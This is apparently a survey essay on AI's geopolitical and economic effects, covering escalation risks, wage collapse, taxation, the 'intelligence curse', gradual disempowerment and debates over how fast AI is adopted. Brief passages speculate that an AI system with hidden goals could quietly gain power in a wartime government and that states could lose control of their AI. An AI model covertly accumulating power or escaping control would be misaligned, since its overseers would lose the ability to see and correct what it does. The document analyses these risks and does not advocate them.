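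They do not put numbers into this formula, but it can be illustrated with invented ones. Suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, 10 per cent draw in opposing great powers, 5 per cent of those begin to escalate, and diplomacy contains 95 per cent of the escalations. The yearly risk of a great-power war is 1.5 per cent. If diplomacy contained only 90 per cent, the risk would double, even if the number of conflicts stayed the same.

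Kempkey and colleagues write that no Cold War proxy war turned into a great-power war, though the superpowers sometimes only just prevented it. The superpowers could talk directly, usually had hours to decide, and could distance themselves from their allies' actions. Autonomous weapons might shorten decision time and make it harder for a great power to restrain the side it supports, but AI might also improve crisis management. On balance, Kempkey and colleagues think the danger of such escalation is somewhat likely to grow. They do not estimate the size of the change, and their judgements apply only if highly capable AI reaches smaller states and armed groups.

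More speculatively, they suggest that a government losing a war might use poorly tested AI, or let it replace officials who had fled or died. A system with hidden goals could gain a lot of power this way, where outsiders would struggle to notice.

Middle powers may not gain much power from access to AI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) finds that European companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leading models and that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A copied model could close the gap in model quality overnight, but a country with few chips could run only a small number of copies. In the AI Futures scenario, the countries that adopt Agent-4 know that the United States will eventually leave them behind for this reason. Dangerous knowledge could therefore spread to thousands of groups while most economic and military power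 stayed with a few states.

Negele and colleagues warn that Europe may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and becoming economically and strategically marginal. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on an expert workshop, lists the decline of countries slow to adopt AI among the main dangers, along with attacks by rogue actors. Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order a study of how Europe should prepare, ideally within six months, which would be quick for the European Union but slow compared with an intelligence explosion.

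### Could many actors keep one another in check?

Optimists about a multipolar world point out that defenders would have better tools too. Police forces, hospitals and software companies have far more money than terrorists, and most AI systems would probably work for people who want to live in safety. In RAND's scenario of a democratic coalition, the wide use of AGI makes cyberattacks cheaper and easier to resist. The AI Futures scenario also predicts that early public releases would reduce the danger of concentrated power, because people would see what AI can do and demand more oversight. In that scenario, a faulty AI system kills four hospital patients, and public anger helps persuade the government to act.

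Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one of them builds a trustworthy system. If each of four developers has an even chance and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent, but so is the chance that at least one fails. The offence-defence balance therefore matters as much for AI systems as for weapons. Four developers would be safer than one if trustworthy systems could stop the others, but more dangerous if a single bad system could do irreparable harm.

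Governments might also stop the technology from spreading widely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race towards AGI. When Root adds shared dangers such as misuse and proliferation to the model, he finds that they could create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread. For example, China and the United States would both be worse off if terrorists could make pathogens, whichever country was ahead. An agreement between the few countries that control most of the chips might be enough, at least while AGI still needed large data centres. But such an agreement might not hold. In RAND's Corked Bottle scenario, China and the United States sign a treaty to restrict development after a serious AI accident, and then both secretly break it.

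A coalition strong enough to enforce rules could also use its strength to exclude everyone else. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If larger economies grew faster, 51 of these people could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition, but a shared ideology or a binding promise could reassure them. The competition might then end with one bloc in charge.

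Any coalition's task would be easier if defenders got the most capable systems before attackers did. A head start of a few months could be enough to find and fix the worst flaws in widely used software. It would probably be too short to build vaccine factories and stockpile protective equipment for billions of people, so defenders would need to begin that work before the dangerous systems existed.

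## The case that economic displacement would destabilise politics

A country could avoid war, coups and terrorism during the transition and still fall into turmoil because most of its people had lost their incomes. This could happen while the economy was growing faster than ever. Suppose a country's output is 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and the owners of capital and land receive 40. If AI raises output to 300 but the workers' share falls to 10 per cent, wages fall to 30 and the owners' income rises to 270.

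### Why wages could fall in a growing economy

New machines have generally made the people who work with them more valuable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, report that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain this stability using the example of hammers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the number of hammers grows, each one earns its owner less, while workers become scarcer relative to hammers and are paid more. If robots can do the hammering, owners can keep adding robots without hiring anyone, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners.

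The argument holds only if machines can do practically everything. If people remained essential for even a few important tasks, demand for their work could soar, and labour's share of income might rise. Wages could also climb for years before they fell. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by simulations from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse shortly before full automation.

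Some workers could gain while others lost. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an institute run by Anthropic, models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. Labour's share of output falls to 45 per cent, but because output is larger, total labour income hardly changes. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been, pay in all other jobs is 34 per cent higher, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The first political conflict might therefore be between office workers and electricians. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten electricians too, and the possibility that unemployed people would spend less and so put others out of work.

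### A government that lives on wages

Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise this way, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. In the opening example, a 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18 before AI and 9 afterwards. The government could recover the 18 by doubling the rate, but many more people would need its help, and if public spending had kept pace with output, it would need 54, which is 180 per cent of all wages.

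Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxation towards consumption. In their model, a constant 25 per cent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth, so it reaches the owners of capital when they spend. The consumption tax would stop working if AI systems used most of the economy's output to build more chips and robots, because people would consume little of that output. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate matches how strongly people prefer benefits now to benefits later, commonly estimated at about 4 per cent a year. A higher rate would give people more today but leave less capital to grow.

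Governments could adopt these taxes, but would have to do so before the old revenue disappeared. Korinek and Lockwood recommend improving consumption tax collection now. They also suggest that governments use public investment funds to buy stakes in AI, which would pay out if AI companies became extremely profitable.

### The intelligence curse

A government that no longer depended on taxing wages might also invest less in its workers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A state that relies on income tax earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated, but it would lose this financial reason to invest in health and education if it relied instead on the profits of a few AI companies.

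Drago and Laine take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. But resource-rich countries have fared very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have both had long-serving autocrats, and each received slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that such rulers choose policies based on what they see as threats to their own survival.

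Norway did better than either. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. The finding is encouraging for democracies that lead in AI, since they would start out more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea.

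Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because AI could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Norway's politicians had oil money, but they still needed Norwegians to run the country. Oil also runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy. Oil states therefore illustrate a real danger, but they provide little evidence of how strong democratic institutions would be once the state could run without its citizens.

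### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from governments to the economy and culture. People influence society deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also influence it without trying, because companies, armies and ministries need their work. If AI removed that need, their deliberate influence would weaken too. Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment and think it could become permanent.

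Gradual disempowerment needs no plan, unlike a sudden seizure of power, which other people may also notice in time to resist. The production web in Critch's story of competing companies is an unplanned case, and every AI system in such a case might do exactly what its owner asked. In government, a minister lets AI draft a law because it works faster. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and what existing ones mean. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably while most of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

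Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. If the state paid everyone's income, citizens would depend on the state far more than the state depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing this imbalance.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A recession or a public backlash might give people time to change course. A sudden arrival of superintelligence would leave fewer such chances, and the same steps could happen within a few years. However, a war or a coup might decide who held power before the process had gone far.

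### Who would own the gains

If most income went to property owners, the distribution of property would matter far more than it does now. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. Real estate, usually their own home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or electricity, and its land is often a small part of its price. The money needed to buy a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

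Shares in companies that use AI would probably earn much more, and shares in new AI companies would probably earn even more. Most people can't buy shares in these new companies directly, and privately held companies have grown from 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 per cent today. The owners of scarce chips would also do well at first, but rapid progress would make each generation of chips obsolete sooner. Drago and Laine expect landlords and energy companies to make more money than ever, but Trammell and Patel think that natural resources, which earn only about 5 per cent of world income, may continue to earn a low share until solar panels and robot factories begin to fill the available space.

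Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect it to go even higher without redistribution, because shares are much more unequally owned than wealth in general. The highest national income figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

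These projections assume that property rights survive. A share is valuable only if courts will enforce the owner's claim, and most shareholders would control neither the courts nor the machines. A government could nationalise AI companies, and whoever took power in a coup could ignore the shareholders. Trammell and Patel think voters would find it easier to tax the rich, since high incomes would no longer reward hard work and people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved. Owners who expected this would have a reason to move their capital abroad or to weaken democracy before the taxes took effect.

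### The cost of compensating workers

Rapid growth would make it cheap to compensate workers. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) compares workers' total income with what it would have been without AI, assuming that the economy would have grown by 2 per cent a year and labour's share would have stayed at 60 per cent. In one scenario, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, and labour's share falls to 22.9 per cent after ten years. Workers would then need 60 × (1.02/1.10)¹⁰ ≈ 28.2 per cent of output to be no worse off, so the government would have to transfer 5.3 per cent of output to them.

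The result depends on the growth rate. If labour's share fell just as far but growth rose only to 3 per cent, the same formula gives a transfer of more than 31 per cent of output. Drago and Laine cite economic modelling that suggests growth fast enough to pay for a generous universal income would come only with general-purpose robots. Office workers could lose their jobs years before then.

Marginal Revolution suggests that the United States could compensate workers partly by cutting payroll taxes, which raise about 6 per cent of GDP, and taxing consumption instead. But payroll taxes are levied on wages, so at the same rates they would raise only about 2.3 per cent of GDP once labour's share had fallen to 22.9 per cent. Abolishing them would then cover less than half of the transfer.

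Growth would improve the government's finances, but largely in a way that voters might not like. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a mild scenario in which productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year and everyone's income rises in proportion. After thirty years, federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of GDP than it would otherwise have been. About three-quarters of that improvement comes from pensions and public services falling behind other incomes. If voters insisted that these keep up, much of the gain would disappear.

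The economic case for redistribution is still strong, since a country with three times the output could afford to protect everyone. The political record is less encouraging. Drago and Laine cite the historian Walter Scheidel, who found that large reductions in inequality have followed only total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Keeping workers' incomes from falling is a much smaller goal, however. In the 10 per cent growth scenario, meeting it would leave workers with 28 per cent of output instead of 60, so inequality would still rise sharply.

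### Asset prices and capital flight

Expectations about AI could destabilise an economy before AI had changed much. A simple formula values a share at its next dividend divided by the difference between the return investors require and the rate at which they expect dividends to grow. With a dividend of 4, a required return of 6 per cent and expected growth of 2 per cent, the share is worth 100. If investors come to expect growth of 5 per cent and require a return of 8 per cent, it is worth 133. If they expect the same 5 per cent growth but require a return of 12 per cent, it is worth 57.

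Interest rates could rise because people who expect to be rich save less, and because AI companies borrow heavily to build data centres and power stations. Dynan and colleagues note that foreign investment could hold American rates down, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. Higher rates would be dangerous for governments with large debts. American federal debt is about 101 per cent of GDP, so if rates rose by five percentage points, interest would eventually cost an extra 5 per cent of GDP a year. That is almost as much as the transfer to workers in the 10 per cent growth scenario, and the government might have to pay it before the growth arrives.

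Capital could leave countries that raised taxes on it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes no more than a year. Robot factories would also need few local workers, so they could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that this argument involves many separate issues, such as how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

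### Countries without AI industries

For the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers who became much more productive once foreign equipment and methods arrived. If machines could replace those workers, companies would have little reason to build factories there. Trammell and Patel expect that this catch-up growth would then slow or end. A country's relative income would depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

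Natural resources would help only a few countries. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there. But if resources earn only 5 per cent of world income, even owning all of them would not make the poorest countries rich. Foreigners also own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

A country that imported its AI could still tax AI services sold to its people, and Korinek and Lockwood think existing sales taxes could do this. But the tax would raise little if people had lost their incomes, and the profits would still fall under another country's tax system. Drago and Laine doubt that rich countries would pay a basic income to foreigners, and they expect less immigration once employers no longer need workers. A poor country might face higher world interest rates and lose its export jobs without getting any of the growth. Its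 government could become unstable even if the AI powers looked after their own citizens.

### Would lost income lead to unrest?

Poverty alone is a poor predictor of revolution. People who are struggling to survive often lack the time, money and leaders to organise a revolt, and they need some hope of winning. Equatorial Guinea's president has ruled since 1979, although most of his people are poor. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, but elections continued as usual. In Germany, however, mass unemployment in the early 1930s helped bring the Nazis to power.

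The scholar Peter Turchin puts more weight on competition within the elite. He argues that a society becomes unstable when it produces more people who expect wealth and high office than it has positions for. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead discontented poorer people. A small loss of positions can greatly increase the number who miss out. If 120 people compete for 100 positions, 20 miss out, but if AI removes 20 of the positions, the number doubles to 40.

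AI seems well suited to producing this kind of frustration. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first, then cut jobs further up the hierarchy. Graduates would lose the careers they had trained for while established executives kept theirs. A basic income would not restore those careers, and Drago and Laine doubt that high earners would accept the same payment as everyone else. But the theory is hard to test, because historians can disagree about who counts as elite and most societies contain disappointed people who never rebel.

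Unemployed people would have plenty of time for politics, but a strike has no force if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Trammell and Patel note that people whose labour is no longer needed may still be able to cause destruction, for instance with biological weapons, and that this could force rulers to listen. The threat of such attacks would also give rulers an excuse for harsher surveillance.

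Unrest is therefore most likely after many people have lost their jobs but before machines can do the work of the police and the army. Once a ruler had such machines, the outcome that Drago and Laine fear could be very stable. A government that began sharing the gains while it still needed its citizens' cooperation would have a much better chance of getting through the earlier period peacefully.

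### What the labour market shows so far

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American company payroll records up to June 2026 and finds no economy-wide displacement linked to AI. It does find a growing gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Since November 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones, so roughly half of the gap comes from that growth.

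The details are consistent with AI being responsible. Companies are mostly cutting back on hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and the losses are greatest where people use AI to automate tasks. Young workers have lost ground in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in jobs that rely on practice. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

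But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the payroll data. Base pay has barely reacted so far.

Even clear proof that AI caused the gap would reveal little about superintelligence. Today's systems take over some tasks and leave the rest to people, whereas superintelligence with capable robots might leave employers with no need for people. Korinek and colleagues say the small effects so far could mean either that AI will never change the labour market much or that an extreme change has only just begun. Wages might rise before they collapse, so several more years of good figures would not rule out an extreme change. Tax records might give an earlier warning of the political danger. Drago and Laine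 suggest watching whether rich countries' finances begin to resemble those of oil states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

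## The case that institutions would have time to adapt

Some people expect that even a sudden technical breakthrough would change society slowly, giving governments years to pass laws, retrain workers and negotiate with rivals. The small effects of AI on employment so far are consistent with this view, which is compatible with continued AI progress. Its supporters distinguish between inventing a capable system, adopting it across an economy or an army, and converting it into wealth or power. They argue that faster research mainly speeds up invention.

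Suppose a new weapon normally takes 15 years to change the military balance. Research takes five years, turning the idea into a reliable product takes three, building factories and producing the weapon in quantity takes five, and training the forces that use it takes two. If AI makes research ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls only to 10.5 years, and even instant research would leave rivals ten years to respond.

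### What slows each step

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They call AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, not because they expect its effects to be small. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that they would expect slow change even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, because AI brings benefits and risks only when people use it.

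In slides for a talk on the same argument, Narayanan divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Benchmark tests | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
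| Adaptation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A new method can be far from a useful product. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. If a system invents a precedent in one document out of a hundred, somebody still has to check all hundred. Slow adoption can also hold back invention, because some skills can be learned only through practice. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn on real roads but could not be deployed there in large numbers until they were safe.

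Organisations often have to change before they benefit much from a new technology. When factories switched from steam to electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and gained little. The larger gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around small motors on individual machines. Some changes also need many parties to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the cost of not modernising it is obvious.

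Construction and energy also cause delays. A robot factory needs a site, machine tools and a supply of parts, and a data centre can wait years for a grid connection. An army has to test a new weapon, find the money for it, and train officers to use it and mechanics to repair it.

Public trust can disappear much faster than it grows. Leicht points out in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy* that nuclear power stalled in the United States after the Three Mile Island accident and that the Soviet Union grew wary of it after Chernobyl, although both countries had strong reasons to want it. But neither accident ended either country's nuclear weapons programme. Distrust may therefore slow military AI much less than it slows AI in hospitals or schools.

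Slow adoption can prevent some harm as well as delay it, because industries that adopt a technology later can learn from the mistakes of those that go first. If every industry adopted a technology at once and it turned out to be dangerous, many of them might be unable to go back.

### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these delays come from outside the AI system, so better design could not remove them. An AI that rewrote its own code would still lack data that nobody had collected, permission to run a clinical trial, or the legal authority to command troops. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people can and should keep many of these limits in place.

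Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superhuman ability would be as useful as most people assume. Computers far outperform people at chess because the game rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan thinks most tasks are unlike chess. Medical research, for instance, is limited mainly by what people already know. The two make a similar argument about forecasting elections, where chance limits accuracy and a trained team with simple tools may already be close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than such teams. Even if tests refuted this prediction, their argument about adoption could still be right, since they note that their economic and safety claims rest on largely separate reasoning.

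Radiology is their most striking example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. This may be because a job involves more than its list of tasks, such as taking responsibility for a diagnosis. According to Narayanan, the explanation does not seem to be that radiologists still outperform AI at some identifiable task.

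Forecasters have also found AI's social effects much harder to predict than its capabilities. In 2021, Kokotajlo published forecasts for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that his technical predictions were eerily accurate but that his predictions about society mostly went in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. This is an equally good reason to distrust detailed scenarios of upheaval and confident predictions of calm.

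Because of this uncertainty, they advise making society more resilient to many possible shocks, for example by protecting a free press and fair labour markets. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, because this would concentrate power and make the shock more sudden if the technology escaped. This advice could be dangerous if they are wrong about the pace of change, because measures such as protecting a free press would not stop an engineered pathogen. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improves its own design. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near this, but that judgement looks less secure now that coding agents do part of the work of AI research.

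### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether self-improvement would lead to superintelligence at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that defenders of the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person assume a rate of growth they have not justified.

One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, but only because companies kept spending more on research. By one estimate, keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

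He also doubts that better hardware brings a proportional gain in intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Nobody would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in performance. If each doubling of the transistor count adds the same amount to performance, repeating the past half-century's gains would take about 25 more doublings, which is another 33-million-fold increase.

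Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, however. Under the standard chess rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and 800 points to a hundred to one. Steady gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The odds of winning may be the more relevant measure for questions about power.

Thorstad also answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in the results. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who helped to create the computer although his abilities were not vastly greater than an average person's. Thorstad finds this argument weak because one great leap does not show that each improved designer would make another just as large, many times in a row.

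Thorstad thinks that the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen is ambitious enough to need strong evidence, and that its defenders have not provided any. He does not claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. The most serious reply comes from growth economics. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, describe how AI could make economic growth about ten times faster. An economy can't quickly double its human workforce, but it could build twice as many AI workers, whose output would pay for still more of them and for more research.

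The result depends on how much of production comes from things people can keep building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* reports that Erdil and Besiroglu get accelerating growth even if doubling all machines and AI workers multiplies output by only 2^0.68, or about 1.6. Output less than doubles because land and other fixed inputs do not double, so the rest of the growth has to come from new ideas. If doubling research eventually makes the economy 25 per cent more productive, output doubles (1.6 × 1.25 = 2). If the productivity gain is larger, each round of investment yields proportionally more than the one before.

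The foundation objects that this relies on new ideas fully making up for the scarcity of everything else, which it considers a mammoth assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu also weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and do not express high confidence that explosive growth would occur. The economic model thus shows that diminishing returns alone do not rule out rapid acceleration, but it does not establish how long permits, power stations and supply chains would hold it back.

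### Adoption and the rise of great powers

Slow adoption would also change which country benefits from AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a country overtakes its rivals by adopting a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, more quickly and widely than they do. He says historians have paid too much attention to where new industries began, such as textiles in the first Industrial Revolution and chemicals in the second.

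A country that invents a technology could fall behind one that spreads it through its economy faster. In a hypothetical example, country A invents a technology and extends it to another 2 per cent of its economy each year. Country B gets the technology three years later, but its skilled engineers and flexible companies extend it to another 5 per cent each year. Five years after the invention, both use it in 10 per cent of their economies. After ten years, A has reached 20 per cent and B 35 per cent.

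This does not mean that China would overtake the United States. In an interview with The Wire China, Ding discusses his view that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies through its economy. In the example, Country A is ahead for the first five years. Ding's theory might fail if the technology let A disarm B in that time, because B's better schools and companies would not have time to make a difference.

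New technologies can also change which assets make a country powerful. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *National Power After AI* that the Industrial Revolution made industrial capacity and certain raw materials more important, and that railways favoured countries rich in the ingredients of steel. AI may similarly favour authoritarian governments because of the data they already collect on their citizens. Industrialisation took decades, but a shock can be sudden even when the preparation for it is slow. Germany spent years developing Blitzkrieg, a new way of using motor vehicles and radios that CSET also mentions, and its enemies felt the effects within weeks.

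### From AGI to national power

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applies the same caution to the United States and China. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and concludes that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that built it would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases it might not find any.

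CNAS identifies five ways AGI could change the balance of power. It could speed up economic growth and increase what a country can produce, give its owner more influence over the information people see around the world, or provide new military capabilities. A state could also lose control of its AI on a large scale, or suffer political effects at home as AGI changed its society.

The leading country would probably face loss of control over AI and domestic upheaval before anyone else, and both could weaken it. Its gains in production and military power would depend largely on factories, while a popular AI service could spread its influence abroad much sooner. It could therefore have the world's best AI while its army had barely changed and its politics were already unstable. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, which implies that helping society adapt is part of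 competing with other countries.

CNAS also finds that China's leaders do not treat AGI as the single goal of their AI policy. AGI is becoming a higher priority, but it matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley's, and this may never change. If China puts more effort into adopting useful but less capable systems, that may be a good strategy under Ding's theory.

### How far adoption has gone

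Measures of AI adoption give very different impressions depending on whether they count users or hours of use. Narayanan compares the 40 per cent of American adults who use generative AI with an estimate that people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These ranges imply that AI made each assisted hour about 25 per cent more productive. At that rate, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by 12.5 per cent, which is a large gain but far short of explosive growth.

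Surveys of companies have the same weakness. A firm would answer yes to using AI whether one employee summarises emails with it or the whole business has been rebuilt around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

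They make the same distinction between access and use for ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT switch models automatically, and use rose dramatically, so a small product change had removed an obstacle that looked like slow human learning.

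These figures all date from 2025 or earlier, before the coding agents of 2026. The more recent payroll figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues also fit the slow view. But a low starting level would not give institutions much time if use grew exponentially. If AI handled 1 per cent of working hours and its share doubled every year, it would handle 64 per cent after six years.

### Why the delays might not hold

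*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not show AI will keep behaving like past technologies. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an advanced AI might plan the new layout, order the parts, train the staff and handle the paperwork.

Roots of Progress gives the example of Indian manufacturing, where many small firms rely on relatives as supervisors because the owners find it hard to trust outsiders. This limits how well the firms are run. A reliable AI could supervise work, enforce safety rules and give advice at a fraction of the cost. Poor management is one of the main obstacles to adopting new technology, but AI would provide the management itself.

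If AI made product development and training ten times faster in the weapon example, as well as research, the total would fall from 15 years to six, of which five are for factories and production. AI would shorten those five years too if it could run the construction robots. It would have less effect on delays caused by disagreement. Enough people already know how to modernise air traffic control, but legislatures have to vote for the money, and even excellent advice from an AI cannot make them do so.

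Cyberattacks are the strongest objection to the slow view. They need no new factories, and without the five years for production, the same example takes one year. The superhuman hacking that Aschenbrenner expects might need only a few hundred people in an intelligence agency. The rest of the economy could carry on as before, so no one could foresee an attack from national adoption figures. However, Fearon argues that a cyberattack on a nuclear power's command systems would probably have only temporary effects.

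Time also helps only if institutions use it. OpenAI compares the present to the early Cold War, when governments and scientists needed decades to rebuild the security order around new weapons and had some harrowing close calls in the meantime. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an American-Chinese agreement on AI arms control. He described the races between companies and between the two superpowers as barely controlled, limited only by money and physics. CNAS notes, however, that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

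Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, the time each round of improvement takes. This would be an inexpensive way to measure how much time remains, and a sharp fall in generation times would warn governments that their usual procedures were becoming too slow. He cautions that even without runaway growth, AI research might advance too fast to manage.

Even if the delays are real, governments may not believe in them. Slow adoption would make war less likely by giving rivals time for many small bargains, as in the earlier example of states A and B, but only if the weaker side expects the shift in power to be slow. Frelinger and Mueller warn that an all-out race to AGI would endanger the United States if states merely expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

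Rivals may also struggle to tell how far the shift in power has gone. CNAS describes four phases, in which the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it, but says these may blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. Although CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, it advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. If Chinese planners are making similar preparations, the two countries could fight over a shift in power that would have taken decades to arrive.

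## Would an early lead grow or shrink?

If economies and armies took years to absorb superintelligence, the countries behind the leader could use those years to catch up. Their success would depend on how quickly they could copy the leader, and on whether its lead kept making it richer and its AI better.

### When a larger economy pulls away

Countries have recently doubled their output about every thirty years. Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson argues that AGI and capable robots could end this pattern through the same feedback between output and AI workers that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

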